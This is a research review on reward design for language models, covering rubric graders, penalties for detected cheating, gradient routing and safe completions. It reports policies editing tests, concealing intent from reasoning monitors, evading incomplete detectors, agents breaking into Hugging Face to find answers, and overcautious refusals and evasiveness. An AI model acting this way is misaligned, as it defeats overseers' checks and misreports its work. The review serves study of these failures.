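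To find out how the graders went wrong, the researchers had GPT-5.4 explain 53,447 false credits and then sorted the explanations. Three kinds of mistake were about equally common (the examples are invented):

- The grader gives full credit when a response meets only part of a criterion (36%). If the criterion asks for a dose and a reason, it accepts the dose alone, although its instructions tell it to require both.
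- The grader credits something the response does not say (35%). When a response recommends a small first dose, the grader assumes that it has also explained the danger of a large one.
- The grader accepts a statement that is on the right topic but makes a different claim (29%). A criterion requires the response to say that plasma increases more than red blood cells during pregnancy, and the grader accepts a general remark about changes in the blood.

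The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, with the three kinds in nearly the same proportions. A developer could reduce the first kind by splitting compound criteria, but the other two depend on how carefully the grader reads.

A panel of leading models is too expensive for many developers, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write ten responses, and measured how much less likely the policy would be to write the same responses without seeing the rubric. This difference shrinks as the policy learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In every run, it was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

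### Planting a bias in the grader

Real graders have many biases at once, which makes it hard to show that a particular one caused a policy to deteriorate. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added a known bias to the reward:

reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if the response has a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, phrases of blessing, praise for the response itself and a fixed format. The researchers tested each feature on medical questions and general instructions, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

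The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight cases. It began adding blessings to medical answers after about 68 steps, but took 460 to 478 steps to start praising itself. It found a feature sooner when that feature tended to appear in good answers early in training. This may be because rewarding good answers also reinforces the feature, but six cases are too few to establish the pattern.

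On HealthBench, the model scored 42.8% before training, 47.4% after training with the ordinary rubric score, and 36.1% after training with the bonus for self-praise. This is stronger causal evidence than Mahmoud and colleagues have, because the two training runs differed only in the bonus. The bias is artificial, though, and a real grader's mistakes are less regular and may be harder to exploit. The experiment also covers only mistakes in grading, not criteria missing from the rubric.

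Because the biases were known, the researchers could also test ways of detecting hacking. Their best agent read the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, without being told about the bonus. It estimated when the hacking began in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Two simpler monitors that examined one step at a time each missed three of the six.

### When the rubric leaves out what makes an answer bad

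An accurate grader removes measurement error, but the rubric can still leave out qualities the reward was meant to capture. Mahmoud and colleagues found a large omission of this kind in the medical run with the strong grader. Judges from the three leading model families compared the policy's answers before and after reinforcement learning. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

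The judges without the rubric also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. They covered more of the rubrics' criteria but also contained more false claims.

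The researchers attribute this to the rubrics, which mostly rewarded adding things. They sorted nearly 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a particular style. Only 8.6% went to avoiding faults, such as errors or invented details. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of fault-avoidance criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

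A rubric writer can list the facts that a good answer needs, but not all the ways an answer can be misleading or long-winded. A general criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" covers many of these faults, but the grader then has to find the errors itself.

Mahmoud and colleagues caution that the link between the kinds of criteria and the worse answers is a correlation, because they did not train another policy with different weights. They add that they ran each configuration only once and that their judges were also language models, which may share blind spots. Each judge did agree fairly well with medical and science experts in a separate check.

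The judges without a rubric were not neutral either, because they were told to pay special attention to factual errors and to rate a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several mistakes. Those standards are reasonable for medical advice, but they count against what the training had encouraged. A reader who cared more about completeness might prefer the trained model more often. The result also varied with the questions. On HealthBench prompts, the same model's average overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41.

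### Hiding some of the criteria

A policy can exploit a grader's mistake most easily if the same criterion earns points at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) therefore leaves out a random 30% to 50% of a rubric's criteria each time its prompt comes up in training. The grader scores all responses in a GRPO group on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison is fair. A response that is better in many ways will usually still score higher than the others, but one whose advantage depends on a single trick often loses it.

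GPT-4o-mini graded the training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about twenty times as much, graded the tests. These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, as marked by Sonnet:

| Test | Training | Best score | Average late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench-Hard | Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| HealthBench-Hard | Half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| ResearchQA | Full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
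| ResearchQA | Half the criteria dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout made the later decline smaller but hardly changed the best score. A developer who stopped training at the right moment would get most of the benefit without dropout, but would need a better judge or a reliable warning sign to find that moment. Dropping about 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than dropping none, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered the task.

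Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria test the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out only one time in eight. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together raised the late scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points.

The researchers ran nearly every configuration once. Sonnet also graded the answers against rubrics, so these results show only that the policy met more of the rubrics' criteria. They don't measure qualities the rubrics left out, and dropout can't add the missing criteria.

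### Testing and repairing a rubric

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can write a sound rubric for questions that the evidence does not settle. In one task, the user demands an exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents supplied contain no prevention trials. A rubric written by Claude Sonnet gave full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", treating a lack of evidence as evidence of no effect. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, while an honest answer that no probability could be derived scored 36.

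In each test, one model writes the rubric and Claude Opus 5 tries to write an answer that exploits it. The rubric fails if a dishonest answer scores at least as high as the honest one. On 150 tasks, failure rates ranged from 8% for rubrics by Claude Opus 5 to 26% for those by GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 especially hard tasks, they ranged from 36% to 98%. Rubrics based on the researchers' own statements of what the evidence allowed never failed on the hard tasks, but this result is less impressive than it sounds because those statements also determined which answers counted as dishonest.

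Telling the model to reward faithfulness to the evidence helped somewhat. On the hard tasks, the failure rate fell from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 36% to 22% for Opus 5, though the change for Opus could be due to chance.

The failure rates also depend heavily on which model judges whether an answer is dishonest. For one set of 45 rubrics and answers, the rate was 33% with Opus 5 as the judge, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Qin and colleagues did not train policies on the rubrics, so their figures show how often a determined attacker succeeds, not how often a policy would learn to do the same.

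An attacker can also help improve a rubric. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one language model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, another confirms that the answer has a serious fault, and a third revises the rubric so that the answer loses points. This process runs for up to seven rounds before policy training begins. In one example, the original rubric gave full marks to an answer that correctly named Paris as the capital of France but placed it in Asia.

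Repaired rubrics gave the better of two responses the higher score 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one go and 74.0% for the best competing method. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible faults instead of writing an actual bad answer. The gain did not come from making rubrics much longer, since the average number of criteria on one benchmark rose only from 4.4 to 4.7.

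They then trained three small policies on 2,000 real user requests and tested them on general benchmarks. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the length-corrected AlpacaEval score rose from 28.9% to 33.6%, compared with 32.4% for the best competing rubrics. The researchers did not measure reward hacking during training, so this is only indirect evidence that the repairs reduced it.

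These results also limit what we can conclude from the study by Mahmoud and colleagues. The AlpacaEval judge compares answers without seeing the training rubric, but even the unrepaired rubrics raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score, to 30.2%. Training on rubrics therefore does not always lower the ratings from a judge that lacks the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues used many more prompts, and about 26 criteria for each. Either difference could have encouraged longer answers, but nobody has tested them separately.

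Repairing a rubric before training can miss tricks that the policy discovers later. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) update the rubric during training, using OpenAI's o3-mini to compare pairs of responses and extract new criteria. A Qwen model trained this way did better than models trained on fixed, human-written rubrics or on a judge's overall score. The test rubrics contained none of the new criteria, so adding them did not simply train the policy on the test. But the test still scored answers with rubrics, so it is unclear whether a judge without one would also have preferred this model's answers.

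## What does penalising detected cheating teach a model?

The obvious response to a policy that cheats on its tests is to subtract points whenever a detector catches it. The detector can be a program that checks whether the policy has changed the test file, or a language model that reads the response. Unlike a penalty for length or format, a penalty for cheating applies only to what the detector catches. The penalty can bring back honest work if the detector recognises every kind of cheating the policy might try, but if it misses one kind, training moves the policy towards that kind.

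### When cheating stops paying

Suppose cheating always earns 1 point, while honest work on the same task succeeds 40% of the time and so earns 0.4 on average. The detector catches a share d of the cheating and subtracts p points each time:

average reward for cheating = 1 − d × p

Cheating pays less than honest work once d × p exceeds 0.6, so the penalty has to grow as the detector gets worse:

| Share of cheating caught | Penalty must exceed |
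|---|---|
| 100% | 0.6 |
| 90% | 0.67 |
| 50% | 1.2 |
| 10% | 6 |
| 0% | No penalty is enough |

The penalty also has to grow with the difficulty of the task. If the detector catches half of the cheating, a penalty of 0.2 is enough when honest work succeeds 90% of the time, but the penalty must exceed 1.9 when honest work succeeds 5% of the time. False alarms raise the required penalty further because honest work loses points too. If the detector also flags 10% of honest responses, the penalty for the original task must exceed 1.5 instead of 1.2.

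Now suppose there are two ways to cheat, and the detector catches half of the first kind and none of the second. With a penalty of 2, the average reward is 0 for the first kind, 0.4 for honest work and 1 for the second kind. Raising the penalty to 10 lowers the average for the first kind to −4 and leaves the second at 1. Both kinds had the same average reward before the penalty, so the penalty makes the second kind the better way to cheat.

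Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, compares this to natural selection and adds the cost of effort to the calculation. In his model, a caught cheat loses its 1 point, any cheating costs k, and concealing it costs c more. Suppose the detector catches 90% of open cheating and 20% of concealed cheating, k is 0.05 and c is 0.1. Then

open cheating = 1 − 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.05

concealed cheating = 1 − 0.2 − 0.05 − 0.1 = 0.65

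If honest work on a solvable task earns 0.8 after its own costs, the penalty succeeds there. On an unsolvable task, honest work earns nothing, so concealed cheating wins unless the detector catches more than 85% of it. A policy that can't tell which tasks are solvable does best to cheat whenever it puts the chance that a task is unsolvable above about 19%. (At that point, honest work earns 0.81 × 0.8, or 0.65.)

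A large enough penalty on top of the lost point would deter concealed cheating too, as long as the detector flags it more often than honest work. In this example, the extra penalty would have to exceed 3.25 points if the detector had no false alarms, and 6.5 if it flagged 10% of honest responses. But to set the penalty, the developer would need to know how much concealed cheating the detector misses, which its flags do not show.

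Unsolvable tasks are common in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and searched for the solutions. Hochberg notes that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, traces the break-in to training that rewards success and penalises only detected violations. He argues that when breaking a safety rule earns more reward on average than keeping it, the policy learns to treat the rule as an obstacle rather than as information about what its writers wanted. Further training can then make the policy better at evading the detector. Separate training in good behaviour may not help if the policy can tell when it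 is being trained that way. Hochberg is more cautious and thinks the incident does not establish that training against a detector taught the agents to conceal anything.

These calculations show which behaviour earns the most reward, but a policy can learn only from behaviour that it tries. If concealed cheating is very rare at first, the penalty may appear to work for a long time before concealed cheating spreads.

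### A detector that sees every cheat

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence for penalties, using a small test environment built around a number game. The policy must combine given numbers to reach a target, using each number once. For example, it can reach 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10 with 83 − 96/6 − 10.

The policy gets two files, one with the numbers and target and one with the test, and it returns edited versions of both. This makes it possible to calculate two rewards:

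- The visible reward is 1 if the returned test passes.
- The true reward is 1 if the answer solves the original problem.

A response that earns the first but not the second has cheated. On the problem above, one trained model changed the target to 175, which it could reach, and another replaced the test with one that always passes.

When the researchers used reinforcement learning to train eight models on the visible reward and a format reward, only two learned to cheat. They then had models imitate 15,599 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before the same reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed its test, including the fewer than 200 (about 1.2%) that cheated. After this training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model cheated on 96% of problems.

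The researchers tried to repair this model with a flat penalty:

- A correct response earned 1.
- A response that cheated earned 1 − p, with p set to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75.
- A response that failed its test earned 0.

Even with the largest penalty, detected cheating received a reward of 0.25, more than an honest failure received. Honest work therefore received more reward on average only where it succeeded more than 25% of the time, or more than 75% of the time with the smallest penalty. As these thresholds suggest, larger penalties suppressed cheating better.

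They compared the penalty with other remedies:

| Remedy | Cheating | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that forbids changing the test | Below 20% | Levelled off near 40% |
| Stricter version of that prompt | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
| Permission to cheat, withdrawn after training | Below 20% | Fell early, then partly recovered |
| Penalty | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
| Cheating examples removed before imitation | Near zero | About 78%, the highest |

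The prompts reduced cheating faster than the penalties did, so a developer who measured only cheating would have preferred them.

Removing the bad examples worked best, but the researchers needed the true reward to find them. They had to calculate it only once, for a fixed set of solutions, whereas a penalty requires detecting cheating in every new response during training. In this game, a program can detect cheating without the true reward by comparing files, because a wrong answer can pass only if the policy has edited something it should have left alone. Where cheating leaves no such mark, the detector needs other evidence, such as hidden tests or the correct answer. A developer who can calculate the true reward for every response can train on it directly and doesn't need a penalty.

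The effect carried over to ordinary programming problems. On HumanEval, a standard set of problems, 38% of the trained model's solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats when there was no penalty, and this fell to 15% as the penalty increased. On the harder LeetCodeDataset, it fell from 14% to 3%. On these tests, the model mostly cheated in a different way, by writing expected answers into its code, so the penalty seems to have reduced a broader tendency to cheat. It did not remove that tendency, since even 15% is above the model's 3% rate on HumanEval before this training. A language model labelled the cheating and agreed only moderately to substantially with human judges, so small differences may not mean much.

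### A detector with a blind spot

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, repeated the number game with a worse detector, which caught every instance of one kind of cheating but missed two other kinds completely. Their 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained to imitate the same solutions, cheated on 4.7% of problems before reinforcement learning.

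With the penalty, the model stopped cheating in the way the detector could catch. But it learned to cheat in one of the ways the detector couldn't catch, doing so on about 26% of problems, up from 1.6% before. The size of the penalty made little difference, as the arithmetic predicts when d is zero. The detector reported no cheating, so a developer who relied on it would have thought the problem was solved.

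The same pattern appeared in six toy tasks with a much smaller model. In one task, the model answered simple questions, such as what colour a banana is, and on some questions it earned extra points for using any of four filler words. The detector recognised only three of the words. After training with a penalty for using those three, the model consistently used the fourth.

Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks and detectors for which penalties would fail, so their results do not show how often penalties fail in ordinary training. Khalifa and colleagues' penalty worked in almost the same game when the detector had full coverage, which shows that coverage can determine whether a penalty works.

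### Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning

Reasoning models often write about a shortcut before they take it, so their reasoning can help detect cheating. A developer might therefore want to penalise any reasoning that mentions an intention to cheat.

A file comparison can detect that a policy has edited a test file, whatever the policy writes about the edit. But if the penalty depends on what the policy writes, the policy can make the same edit, leave out the incriminating words and keep the full reward. It can easily hide almost any cheating this way.

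Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI tested such a penalty in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). A second model read the policy's reasoning, and the policy lost reward when the second model detected cheating. As Hochberg recounts, with prolonged training the policy kept cheating but no longer revealed its intent. Baker and colleagues concluded that developers may need to avoid strong training pressure on a model's reasoning, even if the model performs less well as a result, a loss they call a "monitorability tax".

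Google saw something similar by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give a case in which a penalty for shortcuts had mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has the figures, which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes:

- Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often the reasoning used related terms, fell by 61%.
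- Features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% is a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end, and the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who judged the penalty by the reasoning alone would have seen a large improvement, even though the behaviour got worse.

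This was a small run, not part of any production model. In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning, the amount of discussion stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The increase in shortcuts may have another cause, because a reward with loopholes encourages shortcuts anyway. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

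### Training the cheating into parts that can be removed

Ward and colleagues propose a method called GRAFT that uses a detector without changing the reward. Before reinforcement learning, they add two sets of new neurons to the model, which they call "retain" and "forget", and freeze the original weights. Both sets are active while the policy writes its responses. The detector's verdict determines which set learns from each response:

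- If the detector flags the response, only the forget neurons learn from it.
- If it does not flag the response, both sets learn from it.

After training, the researchers delete the forget neurons. This technique of sending updates to chosen parts of a network is known as gradient routing.

A flagged cheat earns the same reward as an unflagged one, so the policy gains nothing by switching between them. But flagged responses change half as many neurons as other responses do, so training would reinforce them less, which would act like a mild penalty. The researchers prevent this by doubling the update to the forget neurons for these responses.

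In some steps, they also switch off the forget neurons and train the rest of the model on problems without the loophole, which prepares it to work without those neurons.

In the number game, the full model learned to cheat in the detectable way on up to 38% of problems. After the researchers deleted the forget neurons, it cheated in any way on only 1.6%, and it solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before reinforcement learning. When they instead trained both sets of neurons on every response and then deleted one set, the model still cheated on about 22%, so deleting neurons is not enough without the routing.

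The method prevented cheating that the detector could not catch, probably because the policy never learned to cheat in those ways. Once the policy had found a detectable cheat that earned full reward, it had little to gain from finding others.

On two programming tests that had similar loopholes, the differences persisted. These are the percentages of responses that cheated:

| Training in the number game | HumanEval | LeetCode |
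|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1.4% | 11.5% |
| No remedy | 29% | 63% |
| Penalty with the incomplete detector | 7% | 39% |
| GRAFT, forget neurons deleted | 1.2% | 9.9% |

Even the penalty with a blind spot did some good here, though the LeetCode figure varied a lot between runs.

GRAFT also has drawbacks. In the toy tasks, it often made models worse at the intended task than training with a penalty did. Useful skills can end up in the forget neurons and be removed along with them. If the policy starts to cheat on every problem, it produces no honest solutions to learn from, whereas a penalty would push it back towards honest work.

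Training forget neurons on detected cheating can also fail to remove the cheating. In one toy task, the finished model cheated about 60% of the time when researchers swapped the filler words the detector could recognise with those it could not. The method works only if what the forget neurons learn from detected cheating also covers the undetected kinds, which a developer cannot easily check in advance.

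The reinforcement learning experiments used models of at most 8 billion parameters, tasks with a single response, and detectors that followed simple rules. Nobody has shown that the method works when the detector is itself a language model, which is a likely choice for training large agents. The researchers also tested a 32-billion-parameter model, but trained it to imitate recorded coding sessions instead of using reinforcement learning. When explicitly told to cheat, it cheated on none of 99 tasks, while a model trained only on honest sessions cheated on about 30%. Without that instruction, most methods led to so little cheating that they were hard to tell apart. Each method had one training run.

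### Has the cheating stopped?

After adding a penalty, a developer will usually see fewer flags, whether the cheating has stopped or become harder to detect. Hochberg suggests comparing the detector used in training with an independent one that is not used in training or in choosing which version of the model to release.

Suppose a policy cheats openly on 20% of tasks, and both detectors catch 90% of open cheating, but the training detector catches 10% of concealed cheating and the independent one 60%. Before the penalty, each flags 18% of responses. These are two possible results afterwards:

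| What happened | Training detector flags | Independent detector flags |
|---|---|---|
| Open cheating fell to 2% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| All the cheating became concealed | 2% | 12% |

The training detector gives almost the same reading in both cases. The comparison works only if the developer knows fairly well what each detector catches, and it cannot detect cheating that both miss.

A detector is also less trustworthy when the policy can influence the detector's input. A file comparison depends only on the files, whereas a language model that reads the policy's explanation depends on wording the policy chooses. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, has a similar weakness if it reads the policy itself, because training changes that activity. Hochberg reanalysed 266 published training runs and found that running the outputs through a frozen model exposed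 some problems that the trained model's low probe scores had missed. Other problems showed up only in checks of behaviour.

Developers can also close the loophole, so that the model gets no reward for trying to exploit it, even if nobody detects the attempt. For example, making test files read-only stops a model from passing tests by editing them. This works only for loopholes the developers know about.

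Hochberg suggests rewarding the policy for reporting that a task can't be solved. In the earlier example, an honest report would have to earn more than the 0.65 points available from concealed cheating. A policy could misuse this reward on tasks that are merely hard, as it could the option to ask for human help on contradictory tests, so he suggests that the developer check some of the reports and give no reward for false ones. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in included expanding its graders to reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

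According to Hochberg, when OpenAI's misalignment monitors flag a training response, the company leaves its reward unchanged, because a penalty could teach the policy to conceal what the monitors look for. This keeps the monitors more useful as a warning, but training can continue to reinforce the flagged behaviour until someone fixes its cause.

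## Can rules handle behaviour that depends on context and judgment?

Rules can account for differences between cases if their writers foresaw those differences. When a case differs in a way they did not foresee, the rule treats it like the cases they had in mind, which is what critics mean when they call rules rigid. A developer can instead write a general standard, such as "the answer suits this user", but then a grader has to decide what it means.

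### One question from two people

Suppose two people ask a chatbot, "How long can I safely go without eating?" The first is a healthy adult planning a one-day fast for charity. The chatbot should tell him that most healthy adults can manage a day without food, and explain what to drink and when to stop. The second mentioned earlier in the conversation that she is recovering from anorexia. A number of hours could become a target for her, so the chatbot should leave it out and encourage her to talk to the people treating her.

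A rule that rewards complete answers gives the same text the same score in both conversations. The developer can add a second rule that penalizes a response for giving a number of hours if the user has mentioned an eating disorder. This separates the two users, but it also wrongly penalizes giving the number to a nurse who mentions her patients' eating disorders, or to a woman who recovered from anorexia years ago and whose surgeon has told her to stop eating before an operation.

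The list needs four yes-or-no questions to tell these people apart: whether the user has mentioned an eating disorder, whether the disorder is the user's own, whether it is current, and whether a doctor has told the user to fast. The answers can combine in up to 16 ways, although some combinations make no sense. Even with all four questions, the list would not identify a user with diabetes.

The general standard covers diabetes even though nobody considered the illness when writing it, because a grader can recognise that diabetes matters. But the developer no longer knows in advance which answers the grader will accept for the nurse.

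OpenAI's refusal propositions fall between these approaches. They account for some context by first sorting requests into types, but a request that fits no type well still gets the rules for one of them.

### Why no list is complete

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward to a contract. A complete contract would set a worker's pay for every action in every situation, so the worker would always gain most by doing what the employer wanted. Economists and legal scholars have long recognised that people can rarely write one. For example, a seemingly complete contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete because it leaves out exceptions that both sides assume. Neither expects delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

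They list several reasons why contracts have gaps, most of which also apply to rewards:

- People cannot think of every situation.
- Working out and writing down more terms takes effort, and so does engineering a more detailed reward.
- Courts cannot verify some facts, just as developers do not know how to measure some things they would like to reward.
- The parties may leave a gap on purpose, because they expect to renegotiate or to let a court decide once more is known. Developers do something similar when they plan to revise a reward.

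They conclude that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable.

People can work under incomplete contracts because law and custom supply the missing terms, and both sides can count on this when they sign. Suppose a company pays a worker for each box she carries across a room, and someone puts a vase in her path. Her contract does not mention vases, but she walks around the vase because she knows that if she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes has no reason to avoid the vase.

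A rule against breaking vases would not suit every situation. Most people would accept a broken vase if the boxes contain medical equipment for injured patients, but they might not if the vase is also sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing a community's norms into an AI system is as impossible as writing a complete contract, because norms vary so much between places and situations. They propose building systems that can work out the local norms.

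Contract theory also suggests that developers should sometimes reward a measurable goal less strongly than they could. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may neglect creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. A fixed salary gives them less incentive to raise scores but distorts the rest of their work less. Similarly, strongly rewarding a self-driving car for speed could make it less considerate towards other drivers.

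According to *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025), the argument applies to language models because a complete contract would need the right reward for every possible response to every prompt, and there are far too many to consider.

Learned rewards have this problem too, because a reward model has to generalise beyond its labels, and it may or may not generalise sensibly from anorexia to diabetes. If a rule mentions only eating disorders, diabetes never affects the score, but a reviewer can at least see that the rule leaves it out.

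### Did rules make DeepSeek-R1 miss harms?

Rule-based and learned rewards both have gaps, so a model's failure to avoid a harm is not in itself evidence against rules. In *Challenges in Ensuring AI Safety in DeepSeek-R1 Models*, Parmar and Govindarajulu (2025) partly blame rule-based rewards for weaknesses in R1's safety. They argue that these rewards prioritized accuracy and format, so offensive undertones and harms that depended on context often went unnoticed. They also argue that fixed rules could not adapt to new kinds of harm.

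But DeepSeek judged whether R1's responses were harmful with the learned reward model described earlier, trained on 106,000 labelled examples, rather than with the accuracy and format rules. In their summary of the training, Parmar and Govindarajulu describe R1 as relying on human feedback and reward models for safety. They then recommend neural reward models for detecting harms that depend on context, although R1's training already included a neural safety reward.

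If R1 missed subtle harms, one possible cause is that the labelled examples did not cover them. Another is that DeepSeek used learned rewards only in the final 400 steps of the last training stage. Parmar and Govindarajulu do not report an experiment that changes the reward, so they cannot tell these explanations apart.

Their criticism fits R1-Zero better, because DeepSeek rewarded that model only for accuracy and format. Leaving out any rule about harm was a serious omission, but it does not show that a written rule would have been too rigid.

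### One general principle or many specific ones

Mu and colleagues wanted detailed rules because vague ones leave too much to whoever applies them. Some of their raters favoured an American suicide hotline, which also shows that shared norms fill gaps less reliably when the people applying them and the people affected live in different places.

"Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety" suggests combining rules with human ratings rather than writing detailed rules for everything. For an essay, rules could cover points that are easy to state, such as a ban on slang, while human ratings cover qualities such as coherence. The paper also warns that replacing human raters with a language model could magnify the model's biases.

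In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) tested how much a vague principle can achieve by giving the labelling model either specific or general principles. The final reward was always learned, so the experiment compares the principles only as labelling instructions.

The specific principles targeted five traits, including stated desires for power and for self-preservation, with four principles for each trait. The general version had nine principles, all variations on doing what is best for humanity. One was to choose the response that someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer.

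In the cleanest comparison, two reward models were trained on the same questions and responses, and only the principles differed. The general principles worked almost as well as the specific ones on some traits. They did worse on statements in which an AI insists on its own identity, perhaps because these have a less obvious connection to the good of humanity. On these statements, the reward models trained on general principles scored the intended answer higher only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

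The general principles worked well only in the largest reward model, which had 175 billion parameters. The next largest, with 52 billion, did much worse. Today's models can do far more at the same size, so that threshold is unlikely to apply to them, but the result suggests that a vague principle needs a capable model to interpret it.

A 175-billion-parameter reward model trained on general principles and a broader set of questions also recognised harmful responses better than one trained on human ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. This surprised the researchers, because none of its training questions targeted ordinary harmful content.

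The researchers then used this kind of reward to train chatbots. When they added human ratings of helpfulness, the chatbot was about as helpful as one trained with Anthropic's earlier, more detailed constitution, and nearly as harmless. It also expressed much less interest in power or survival. Without those ratings, the chatbot became evasive after about 250 training steps.

The general principles also made the chatbot neutral on nearly all the views and preferences in the test, although none of the nine principles mentions politics or personal opinions. For example, when asked whether it would say "I believe we should welcome immigrants into our country", the chatbot declined to take a position.

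Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that a general principle can lead to unexpected failures. They call it a "potentially huge problem" that the AI system itself has to interpret "good for humanity". Its interpretation presumably depends on its training text, and could vary with language, culture and era. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, adds that developers may struggle to notice a bias in that interpretation before they release the model. Specific principles still gave finer control over particular harms, so Kundu and colleagues see a use for both kinds.

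### From refusals to safe completions

OpenAI's later safety training kept the written policy but made the choice between refusing and complying less strict. Yuan and colleagues show the problem with a strict choice using a technical question about igniting a firework composition from a distance. OpenAI's o3, trained to decide whether to refuse, answered it in full. When they asked for the same information in words that sounded more threatening, o3 refused. The possible harm was the same, but the model had to guess the user's intent from the wording.

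The new method, called safe completion, judges the response instead. For each response, one score s measures how well it follows the safety policy, and another score h measures how helpful it is. Both run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

reward = h × s

A response can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering something useful in its place, such as a safe alternative or a clear explanation of the refusal. Here are some invented scores for a request that the model can't safely answer in full:

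| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Refusal with no explanation | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Refusal with useful safe alternatives | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Detailed answer with a minor violation | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

In the reward designed by Mu and colleagues, a high enough helpfulness score could outweigh a serious violation. Multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores prevents this, because a safety score of 0 makes the whole reward 0. As the last row shows, a minor violation can still increase the reward if it makes the answer much more helpful.

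OpenAI also rewrote its policy on wrongdoing. Under the old policy, the model refused if the user seemed to want advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new policy depends on whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier. For example, the model may describe common methods of car theft in broad terms but not give detailed instructions. A firm rule still applies when users state that they want to cause harm, and the model should then refuse to give even general information that the policy would otherwise allow.

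To test the method, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which used safe completions but differed from o3 in many other ways. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, judged responses to 2,000 real prompts about illicit behaviour:

| Model | Rated safe | Judged more helpful than its counterpart |
|---|---|---|
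| Matched model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Matched model, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness comparisons were ties. Safe completions also reduced the share of clearly unsafe responses by a third in the matched pair. GPT-5 Thinking's share was half that of o3.

A larger test used about 9,000 ChatGPT prompts, with a language model as the grader. In the matched pair, safe completions improved safety mainly on requests whose purpose could be legitimate or harmful. Safety fell slightly on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though the researchers think the extra failures were probably minor.

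On malicious requests overall, helpfulness rose by more than 1 point on a scale from 1 to 4. Part of this gain comes from the scale itself, which gives a bare refusal 1 point and a response with general safety advice 2. A user who wanted the forbidden information might not find the advice any more helpful than a bare refusal.

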